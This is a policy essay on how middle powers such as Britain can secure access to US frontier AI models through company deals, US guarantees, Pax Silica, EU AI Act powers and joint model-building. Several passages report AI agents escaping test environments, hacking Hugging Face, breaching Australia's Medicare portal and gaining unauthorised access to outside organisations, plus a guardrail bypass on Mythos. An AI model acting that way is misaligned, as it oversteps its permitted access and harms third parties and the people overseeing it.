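*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends that governments negotiate formal partnerships with frontier developers. The country would provide specialised capabilities, such as advanced components, chip manufacturing or the use of AI in a particular field, and receive guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing infrastructure. Such a partnership might suit a country that has little electricity to spare.

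Chatham House advises governments to invest in one or two niches where their country is already strong and to acquire powers to block foreign takeovers. It cites DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, as a warning. Britain welcomed the sale, and eleven years later it signed a memorandum with Google for "priority access" to DeepMind's models.

Its leading example of a successful niche is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But ASML's customers are chip manufacturers, not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Dutch government can't simply hand over a private company's products. To use ASML's position as leverage, the government would have to direct or restrict the company's exports, and Washington would very likely respond to that as an act of the Dutch state.

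In October 2026 the German government signed a joint declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for industry, as Daws reported in *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (2026). Germany's factories and Nvidia's chips give each side something the other can use, but a declaration of intent guarantees neither side anything.

### Competition, speed and a choice of suppliers

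Companies also compete for countries in a way that governments do not. Leicht argues that a national agreement may last longer than a contract with another business and can shut rivals out of a medium-sized market, which is worth a lot to a developer that fears its models will become interchangeable with everyone else's. Developers may also want to spread their capacity across countries, because in any one country local opposition could stop construction and the government could interfere. In March 2026, Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* suggested that other democracies offer worried developers better conditions, as a hedge against the developers' own government.

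Company deals are also quick. Within about a month in 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Argentina, an agreement with Germany and Stargate UK. The Mutual Defence Agreement, by contrast, required a change in American law and then had to lie before Congress for a month. But haste has drawbacks. OpenAI paused Stargate UK less than seven months after Nscale announced it.

A country can also sign with several developers, as Singapore has. Chatham House recommends that governments require the systems they buy to work together, and that they set aside money and negotiate alternatives in advance in case a supplier restricts access. It warns that running several suppliers' systems takes expertise and costs more than choosing one supplier.

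Having several suppliers helps if one of them raises prices or refuses to serve the country. It helps much less if Washington restricts access, because its export rules bind every American developer.

### What has to be true

Leicht's argument works only if companies want what the country offers, have influence in Washington, and will spend that influence on a foreign partner.

Leicht himself used to doubt that they would want it. In his 2025 post *Datacenter Delusions*, he questioned the value of large data-centre projects. He added in the comments that middle powers would struggle against countries with more political will, cheaper energy and friendlier rules. He allowed for one exception: a shortage so severe that even inefficient data centres could make money. His later case for compute-for-access assumes roughly that shortage.

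Britain does badly on speed. The Loughton data centre isn't expected to be connected to the grid until the 2030s, and a developer that needs capacity within two years has little reason to promise much in return for a connection that late.

Some AI companies have more influence in Washington than others. Leicht wrote in his March essay that the US government was in effect trying to "derail if not destroy" one of the country's foremost technology companies. He also described Anthropic lobbying for allies, and added that ideally other developers with better standing would join in.

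The companies with the best standing in Washington may be the least willing to use it, though. Leicht wrote in 2025 that for a developer on good terms with the administration "it's hard to believe any import deal would be worth risking it". A company out of favour with Washington has less to lose by speaking up for Britain, but officials are also less likely to listen. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, which depends more on what companies have actually done for foreign partners than on any contract.

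### Promising what the home state may forbid

The most direct objection is that a company cannot promise what its home state may forbid. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, raised it a week after the order of 12 June, which covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reed cited a Wired report that Anthropic had helped provoke the order by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a company from allied South Korea that American officials accused of having ties to China. Reed thought developers would be powerless in just the situations where a country most needed access.

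Leicht replied that the Fable case was a "red herring". Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everyone, so British and American customers still had equal access. He wants to prevent a different outcome, in which Washington lets a company sell a model freely at home but not abroad. He doubts that officials would have strong security reasons for this, since they would already have let thousands of unvetted American firms use the model.

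His reply fits what happened to customers better than it fits the order, which applied only to foreign nationals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Anthropic suspended the models for all users because it could not verify nationality in real time. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans and cut off only foreign nationals. Leicht argues that the administration wanted to deal with a domestic cybersecurity problem and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. Even if he is right, officials now know that export controls work quickly.

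Leicht concedes more about models that a developer never puts on general sale. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations access to its Mythos models for cyber defence, began with no firms or governments from outside the United States. Leicht expects that a junior partner's firms would have to meet security standards to join such a programme, including standards on links to China, and that the US government would probably set them. He thinks hosting data centres would help only a little. Once a country had met the standards, it would need just one person in the room to say "Maybe we don't screw over our allies in this moment". So for the models with the most security value, even Leicht's approach requires the junior partner to satisfy Washington first.

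### How Leicht's position has moved

In May 2026 Leicht was optimistic that governments and companies could agree on terms, but by 17 June, five days after the order, he was gloomier. "No interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration," he wrote in *The Moonshot* (2026), and he concluded that no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI. He still called access deals and closer economic ties the "best shot", but he also estimated the cost of the alternative, in which allies would build a frontier model together.

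Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he had expected another year to set up compute-for-access deals. He would give up on them if the US government blocked them or stopped chips from reaching data centres in allied countries. He has also conceded that some countries need not pursue data centres. A country that hosts American military bases or supplies key exports might have enough leverage to get a stable deal directly from Washington.

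By October he had apparently shifted again. The economist Cristina Caffarra, a hostile critic, reports that his essay *Alliance Engine* accepts that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy". He now puts more weight on industry, with American developers supplying the models and Europe its manufacturing data and expertise. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), Caffarra objects that this would extend Europe's dependence from cloud services to manufacturing, because whoever controls the combined system would take most of the profit. That dependence also matters for access, because a manufacturer that has built its production around an American model would lose far more from a cut-off than one that uses the model to draft emails, while the developer would still have its other customers.

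## The case for seeking guarantees from the US government

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, drew a different conclusion from the June order than Leicht did. In *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), they argue that junior partners should negotiate for continued access "at government level". Woodward is a professor specialising in cyber security, and Rogoyski wrote Britain's first cyber export strategy while on secondment to the Cabinet Office.

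### Why only Washington can make this promise

A business that depends on a supplier usually worries that the supplier will fail, and it can write penalties for failure into the contract. But the law required the June withdrawal, and Anthropic could not put it right. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. Most had no remedy under their contracts. A tougher contract might have won them compensation, but it would not have kept the models running, so a guarantee against another cut-off has to come from the government that can order one.

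Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Washington already treats countries differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and models, with eighteen close allies at the top. In June 2026 the Commerce Department exempted chosen "trusted partners" from part of its own order. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access terms are "a product of diplomacy", so diplomats can improve them. But the Trump administration rescinded the Biden rule after four months, before its main obligations took effect, so a favourable place in an American rule may not last long.

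Britain can buy computing capacity, testing expertise and modest national models, but it can't reach the frontier of AI at anything like its present scale. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer on which the government's plans rely, draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws some 25 to 35 times as much. The authors think that for a country as well resourced as Britain, the remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical".

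The University of Surrey's press release advised seeking guarantees between governments "rather than through commercial contracts", but the paper recommends a US government guarantee as one of several protections. It also recommends contracts with notice and transition terms wherever a customer can get them, at least two independent suppliers, and a fallback model whose weights the country stores and runs itself.

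That matters because the paper also contains a good argument against relying on such promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because "assurances are never fully credible", as the paper puts it. The paper presents this as a warning to Washington, but it also applies to the paper's own advice. If Europeans did not trust an ally with satellite navigation, it is hard to see why they should trust it with AI. Perhaps the best answer is that the promise only has to hold long enough for users to switch to the fallback.

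Washington has reasons to offer some guarantees. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, says that unilateral control might add to American leverage for a while but could lead allies to depend less on American AI later. In an August letter (US Senate, 2026), senators warned that partners who cannot predict restrictions "will plan around that uncertainty".

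### The British request in June

Britain apparently tried this route the weekend after the order, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Downing Street lobbied the White House to exempt British users, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The New York Post reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies. An American official told the paper that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's repost of the story, *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026).

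Miller (2026) reported in *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* that the British government denied Starmer had sought an exemption. The accounts of the lobbying rely on unnamed sources, and some repeat the Telegraph's account, so it is uncertain exactly what Starmer asked for. A government that had just been refused would also have had reason to play the matter down.

British users got nothing that other foreigners did not. American officials had indicated they were more likely to relax the order for the whole world than for one ally, and at the end of June they relaxed it for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter to Anthropic, and it calls the administration's approach volatile.

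An exemption for British nationals might not have worked anyway, because Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

### Trusted partners at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. At a dinner on the first evening, representatives of several member countries proposed a trusted-partners scheme to Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. The scheme would have let chosen companies or allied countries use the most advanced American models. Three diplomatic sources described it to Reuters as a way to win an exemption from the ban (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

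The idea does not seem to have belonged to any one country, although President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, pressed it hardest in public. He treated AI companies, not just Washington, as important parties. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that he had discussed options with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and planned separate meetings with executives from OpenAI and Meta. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the formula as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

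On the last day of the G7 summit, Macron said he expected progress on broadening access in the coming weeks, but the leaders pledged only closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

The phrase appeared in an American document soon afterwards. On 26 June the Commerce Department authorised the release of Mythos to "specific trusted partners", as the law firm Mayer Brown put it in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The authorisation was given to particular recipients in a letter to one company, so it was much narrower than a right for allied states. Four days later Washington lifted the whole order, including the ban that the G7 scheme was supposed to get around. In August Woodward and Rogoyski still called the June exemptions improvised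 and asked for standing ones.

### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Britain was one of seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). They include the EU, for which the Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

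The *Pax Silica Declaration* comes close to promising access. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology shaping the AI economy, and they name frontier models among the subjects for partnership. But they do not define who counts as a trusted partner, and by using the word "endeavor" they commit only to trying. Six months after the seven founding countries signed the declaration, the US government cut off access for citizens of the other six.

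The group held its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while the order was still in force. For its article *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, The National asked the State Department about the restrictions on Anthropic. A representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said that officials managed the release of advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not come under attack. On that view, cutting off an ally's access can protect that ally, so the ally has little basis for complaint under the declaration.

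Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the summit. It commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They get rather little in return. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post says they have "symbolically agreed" on a common purpose with the United States. It also describes a draft American letter meant to make clear to partners that "you can't have it both ways".

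India got more, at least by its own account. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in its technology ministry, said American officials had told his delegation that access to technology would not end once provided, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. His own words were more tentative. On a day when Indian users could not open Fable 5, he spoke of "an understanding" and added, "I think that was an assurance" (South Asian Herald, 2026).

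Jeffrey Bean rates Pax Silica highly among the available groupings, though he notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* also urges the administration to use Pax Silica to repair the damage. Governments could add firmer terms to it more easily than start a new grouping.

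They would first have to deal with a disagreement about whether junior partners should have fallbacks at home. Woodward and Rogoyski want junior partners to combine American guarantees with models they run themselves. Helberg has called digital sovereignty, the push for homegrown AI infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Yet in February Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. A British negotiator could not be sure which of the two men spoke for the administration.

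### The Manchester Compact

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has sought a much wider agreement. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to mediate a global deal on AI, and he presented the country as an honest broker. On 30 November he outlined a "Manchester Compact" to a parliamentary committee.

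The compact has four principles, which Downing Street set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

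None of these would secure access to a model. The second could bring earlier warning of incidents, and the third could help AISI if the G20 turned it into a rule that developers must admit outside testers. The fourth might work against a junior partner, because Washington could cite the need to keep AI from bad actors to justify another cut-off.

Burnham's role as chairman also makes it awkward for him to seek privileged supply for Britain in the same talks where he wants twenty governments to agree on safety. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but any guarantee of British access would need a separate negotiation.

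### What the company would still be free to do

Even if Washington promised never to block exports of frontier models to Britain, OpenAI could still decline to sell there, raise its prices, or give scarce computing capacity to other customers. Washington would only be authorising a sale, as it did with the submarine reactor in 1958, but this time the supplier would have many other buyers.

Woodward and Rogoyski recognise part of this problem. They think assurances are even less credible for AI than for GPS, because private firms own the technology and have legal duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. They also describe a commercial risk that no export guarantee would cover. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and developers' borrowing has far outpaced their earnings. If investors lost confidence, some services might close, although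 Woodward and Rogoyski think it more likely that other firms would buy the failing developers and run them on different terms.

A promise from Washington not to interfere with testing would not oblige any company to let AISI examine its models. Allied testers might also have to wait, because an executive order of early June provides for companies to voluntarily show the US government the most powerful models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI. Officials set the threshold for those models in secret.

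The US government has more to offer on disclosure. Its testers learn things about new models that the British government would like to know, and it could promise to share their findings if its agreements with the companies allow it.

There are two ways to bring the companies into an agreement between governments. Washington could make supply to allies a condition of the help it gives the companies with exports. Woodward and Rogoyski come close to this when they ask for American export packages, which combine hardware, cloud services and models, to include "enforceable continuity guarantees" and rights to buy a fallback. Alternatively, each company could sign its own contract with the junior partner alongside the agreement between governments. Either way, a guarantee from the US government also needs the companies' signatures.

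### Clauses an agreement would need

The Surrey paper lists four guarantees to ask for: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. It compares these with the assurances that states use to secure energy and defence supplies, but does not draft wording for them. The table adds testing, disclosure and a minimum notice period, and sketches what each government and company might accept.

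| Clause | What Washington would promise | What the company would have to promise |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | To publish the grounds on which it may restrict a model | To say which of its models might meet them |
| Consultation | To consult London before restricting British access, or within days in an emergency | To take part when officials ask |
| Notice | To give 30 days' warning except in a defined emergency | To keep the service running and help customers move |
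| Critical users | To grant a standing licence to listed British bodies | To verify those users and go on serving them |
| Equal treatment | To restrict British customers no more than American ones | To sell in Britain whatever it sells at home |
| Testing and disclosure | Not to delay AISI's tests, and to share its own findings | To give AISI each model by a fixed date before release |
| Remedy | To submit disputes to a joint committee with a deadline | To refund customers and pay for the move to a fallback |

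The notice clause would probably cause the most trouble. Reports suggest that officials acted in June because someone had found a way past the models' safety guardrails, which exposed their ability to find and exploit software flaws. A thirty-day notice period would have left that opening in place throughout, so Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies, and almost any restriction of a frontier model could look like an emergency. Limiting how long an emergency suspension lasts might work better than defining emergencies narrowly. If a suspension lapsed after ten days unless American officials had consulted London and renewed it, they would have had to consult London by the tenth day to keep the June order in force for the eighteen days it lasted.

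The clause on critical users looks easier to operate. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to have developers build systems that preserve access for allied cyber security agencies, operators of essential infrastructure and incident responders, even during a wider restriction. If these organisations were named in a list, the company would not have to check every user's nationality. The Commerce Department showed on 26 June that it can license specific partners. Britain would want such a licence in place before any restriction, since the department took two weeks to issue one in June.

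The US government would want something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect other states to face demands over Chinese technology, security and procurement. Britain could have to accept fewer fallback options in exchange for a guarantee against interruption, particularly if Washington objected to the Chinese models that are among the most capable anyone can download and run.

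## The case for legal compulsion and joint alternatives

A junior partner that decides it cannot safely depend on the companies' promises or Washington's could pass laws that make testing and incident reports a condition of selling AI in the country. It could also build models, or at least fallbacks, with other states in the same position.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. He wrote in September 2026 that a testing institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He was writing about AISI, which cannot legally demand a model, although the European Union can, at least on paper.

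### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale dangers that come with very capable models. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office now does so.

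The AI Office can begin by requesting documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. It can request source code and access to the model through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model, or by other technical means. It must set a deadline and tell the company what fine it risks by refusing. Draft procedural rules would extend inspections to model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

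The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials ask a company to reduce a risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access or supplying misleading information is enough to incur a fine. The company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

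Article 93 also lets the Commission issue a decision making a developer's commitment binding if the developer offers, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk. Britain has no such procedure for the promises OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made in their memoranda. But commitments under Article 93 concern risk, and none of the three articles obliges a company to sell anything.

The European Commission calls its technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where discussion is not enough. It may also have too few staff to use them often. In June 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

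### The dispute over research and testing

The Commission first used its new powers to ask selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A harder case soon followed over two incidents from the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

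OpenAI and Anthropic have each answered two rounds of questions from the Commission. The second round covered how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found either company in breach.

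It may struggle to do so, because both incidents happened during tests. The Act, as Mishcon de Reya quotes it, does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Legislators included this exemption to protect scientific freedom and innovation, but the Act still covers testing "in real world conditions".

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks it very clear that the Act does not cover development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the law inside a test but could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. On this view, the Commission could act on the Hugging Face breach because the platform has European customers. Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

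Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exemption ends when a developer starts to deploy a model, even if only its own staff use it. On that reading, the Act might apply to a powerful model months before customers could use it, although Apollo accepts that the legal position of general-purpose models is uncertain.

The Commission official's argument is reasonable for an agent that breaks into a company serving Europeans. It is little use for pre-release testing, because nobody knows before a test whether the model will escape. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the region, but the exemption makes this doubtful. A country that wanted to make its own version of AISI's work compulsory would do better to write pre-release access expressly into its law.

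### Five months to get Mythos

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 and described it as better than most humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI published an evaluation of a preview version that month. The AI Office also held talks with Anthropic but had not gained access by early May.

Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to call for access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the enforcement powers began in August "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to a rival model, in a letter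 from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its side of the discussions.

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May. Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA could not start until the EU had set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source also told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on terms. Washington's order of 12 June then ended the offer before the EU had been able to use it.

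The order ended on 30 June, but ten weeks passed before Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported his statement on 10 September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had the model within about a week.

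The Commission had no enforcement powers for most of this period, which explains much of the delay. Those powers would not have helped during the eighteen days of the American order. With them, the Commission could have fined Anthropic for refusing access, but the company could not have handed over the model without breaking US law.

The five weeks after 2 August are harder to explain. There is no public sign that the Commission demanded Mythos under Article 92, and Regnier credited the result to "constructive engagement". The Commission may have thought it would get the model sooner by agreement than through a contested legal demand.

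Anthropic could well have contested the demand by disputing whether Mythos was on the EU market, because the company had never put it on general sale. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the Parliament that to operate in the EU, Anthropic would have to come under her office's jurisdiction from August. She was less definite about Mythos and spoke of her hopes for "if and when" the company released it to the public. A threat to ban Mythos from the EU market would have done little while Anthropic was not selling it there.

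Article 92 also doesn't offer everything the EU wanted. Glasswing is for cyber defence, whereas an evaluation under the Act checks whether a company complies with the law or how dangerous its model is. An evaluation would not entitle ENISA, let alone a European hospital or electricity grid operator, to keep using the model for defence.

The EU also had to make secure arrangements for using a powerful hacking tool before it could responsibly receive one, and compelling Anthropic by law could not have done that for it. It is unclear how much of the summer this took.

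The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its approaching enforcement powers influenced Anthropic, though they may have. But OpenAI offered its model in May, before the Commission could fine anyone, so competition between the two companies may have helped ENISA as much as the law did.

### The Medicare breach and the duty to disclose

The case for legal duties is stronger when something has already gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions the breach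 alongside the Hugging Face case.

The memorandum Australia published in April was with Anthropic, so it gave Canberra no claim on OpenAI. If OpenAI had signed the same non-binding text, it would not have helped much either. A minister could have complained that OpenAI had ignored the spirit of the agreement, but could not have fined the company.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes. On 31 July a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had told Brussels about their escaped models before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The contrast with Australia is only suggestive, because the official did not say how soon after the incidents the companies had told Brussels, and both were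 about to publish anyway.

A reporting duty also can't make a company report a breach it hasn't noticed, which could explain part of Australia's wait. But a law can set a deadline that runs from discovery and fine a company that misses it.

Even so, disclosure is probably the best use of legal compulsion for a country of Australia's size. It burdens a developer much less than handing over a model, and the government does not need many testers. The US government would also find it harder to object, since a report of a break-in at a foreign health agency need not reveal how the model works.

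### The risk that companies stay away

Critics of strict rules reply that a company can release its products elsewhere first, or not sell in the strict country. The American lawyer Preston Byrne made a version of this argument in September, writing that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". He was complaining about rules on online speech, and offered no evidence that they had influenced Anthropic.

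The European record is mixed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on complying with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions instead of leaving. But ENISA got Mythos five months after AISI evaluated the preview. Anthropic may have been wary of a regulator, although AISI also had experienced testers and an existing relationship with the company.

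The EU can be strict because its market is so large. A developer might give up Australian or Chilean customers to avoid an expensive test, and that might deter other countries from requiring one. Small countries would be safer if they adopted the same rule together, or accepted one another's tests, so that a developer had to comply only once.

If the Commission used its strongest penalty and withdrew a model from the market, European businesses would lose it just as they lost Fable 5 in June, this time because of their own regulator. Officials can credibly threaten this over a model that seems dangerous, but not to obtain better supply, so in most disputes they would have to rely on fines. Fines could bring a reaction from Washington, which increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, and the Commission has already agreed to scale back parts of the Act for the sake of competitiveness.

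### Building a frontier model together

Brookings accepts that the EU's market has changed how large American companies behave, but argues that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". Some researchers therefore want junior partners to build their own capability, since they cannot be sure of being able to buy it.

The most detailed proposal is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It says mid-sized economies now have two bad choices. They can adopt American or Chinese systems, which the suppliers may later restrict or degrade, or they can limit their use of AI and fall behind. It proposes that these countries develop frontier models in a partnership that all the members govern and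 that guarantees them access.

The proposal's economics depend on the fact that training a model is a huge fixed cost, while the cost of running it rises with every user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the proposal, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Members would share the cost of training, then each would run its own copies on computers it controlled, and no foreign government could stop a copy that was already running.

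The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. The cost of the leading computing cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. A group of rich countries could afford this. But to stay near the frontier, a partnership would have to keep paying for new models and research, and the authors expect it to need tens of billions of dollars of infrastructure.

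They are optimistic about the resources that already exist. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available, since it includes people who left long ago for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. The proposal's own figures on computing power are discouraging. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the rest of the G7 together had 79,000.

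They hoped to narrow the gap with five European "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. But the Commission did not invite bids until 30 July 2026. It offered up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites and hoped investors would add €20 billion. If a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, as Leicht estimates, none of them could open before 2028. Split among seven sites, the full €30 billion would come to a little over €4 billion each, a fraction of what the blueprint expects the leading cluster to cost by then.

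The partners could try to train one model across several sites. GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol are collaborating on techniques that let national centres contribute to shared training without giving up control of their data or machines. The blueprint also cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. A joint developer that did equally well would give its members a strong fallback, though perhaps not a frontier model.

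A joint alternative would still need American chips. Japan's Noetra, a consortium with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to US jurisdiction. Washington could refuse to license the next delivery. This would be slower than the cut-off in June, because installed chips and any models trained on them would keep working. A junior partner would still be dependent, but its position would be considerably better.

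### Keeping a choice of suppliers

Brookings proposes something less ambitious than a new frontier developer. It advises middle powers to keep buying American models while acquiring enough capacity of their own that no single supplier or government can halt their most important systems. Like Leicht, it recommends that users be able to switch suppliers, which it calls portability. Governments would keep openly downloadable models as a fallback, stockpile advanced chips, and share the cost of work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing.

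They would concentrate on AI for machines, factories and infrastructure, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have industrial data and American suppliers are less dominant. Chinese companies are already strong there and often cheaper. Brookings therefore recommends sectors such as health care, railways and electricity, where legal control of a system matters more than its price. Governments would commit to buying one another's products so that developers would have customers from the start.

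Brookings expects the modest aim to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. This estimate is far higher than the blueprint's because it includes energy, semiconductors and the adaptation of industry as well as models. The European and national funds that Brookings considers plausible would provide tens of billions. It suggests joint European borrowing to fill part of the gap, but changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member state's agreement, and opponents would probably challenge new common borrowing in court.

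Washington might also resist. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to chip exports or use security relationships to discourage countries from joining. In its draft letter to partners, Washington also warns them against "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. The likely target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project among allies. A country that started building a fallback might therefore endanger the American supply it needed until the fallback was finished.

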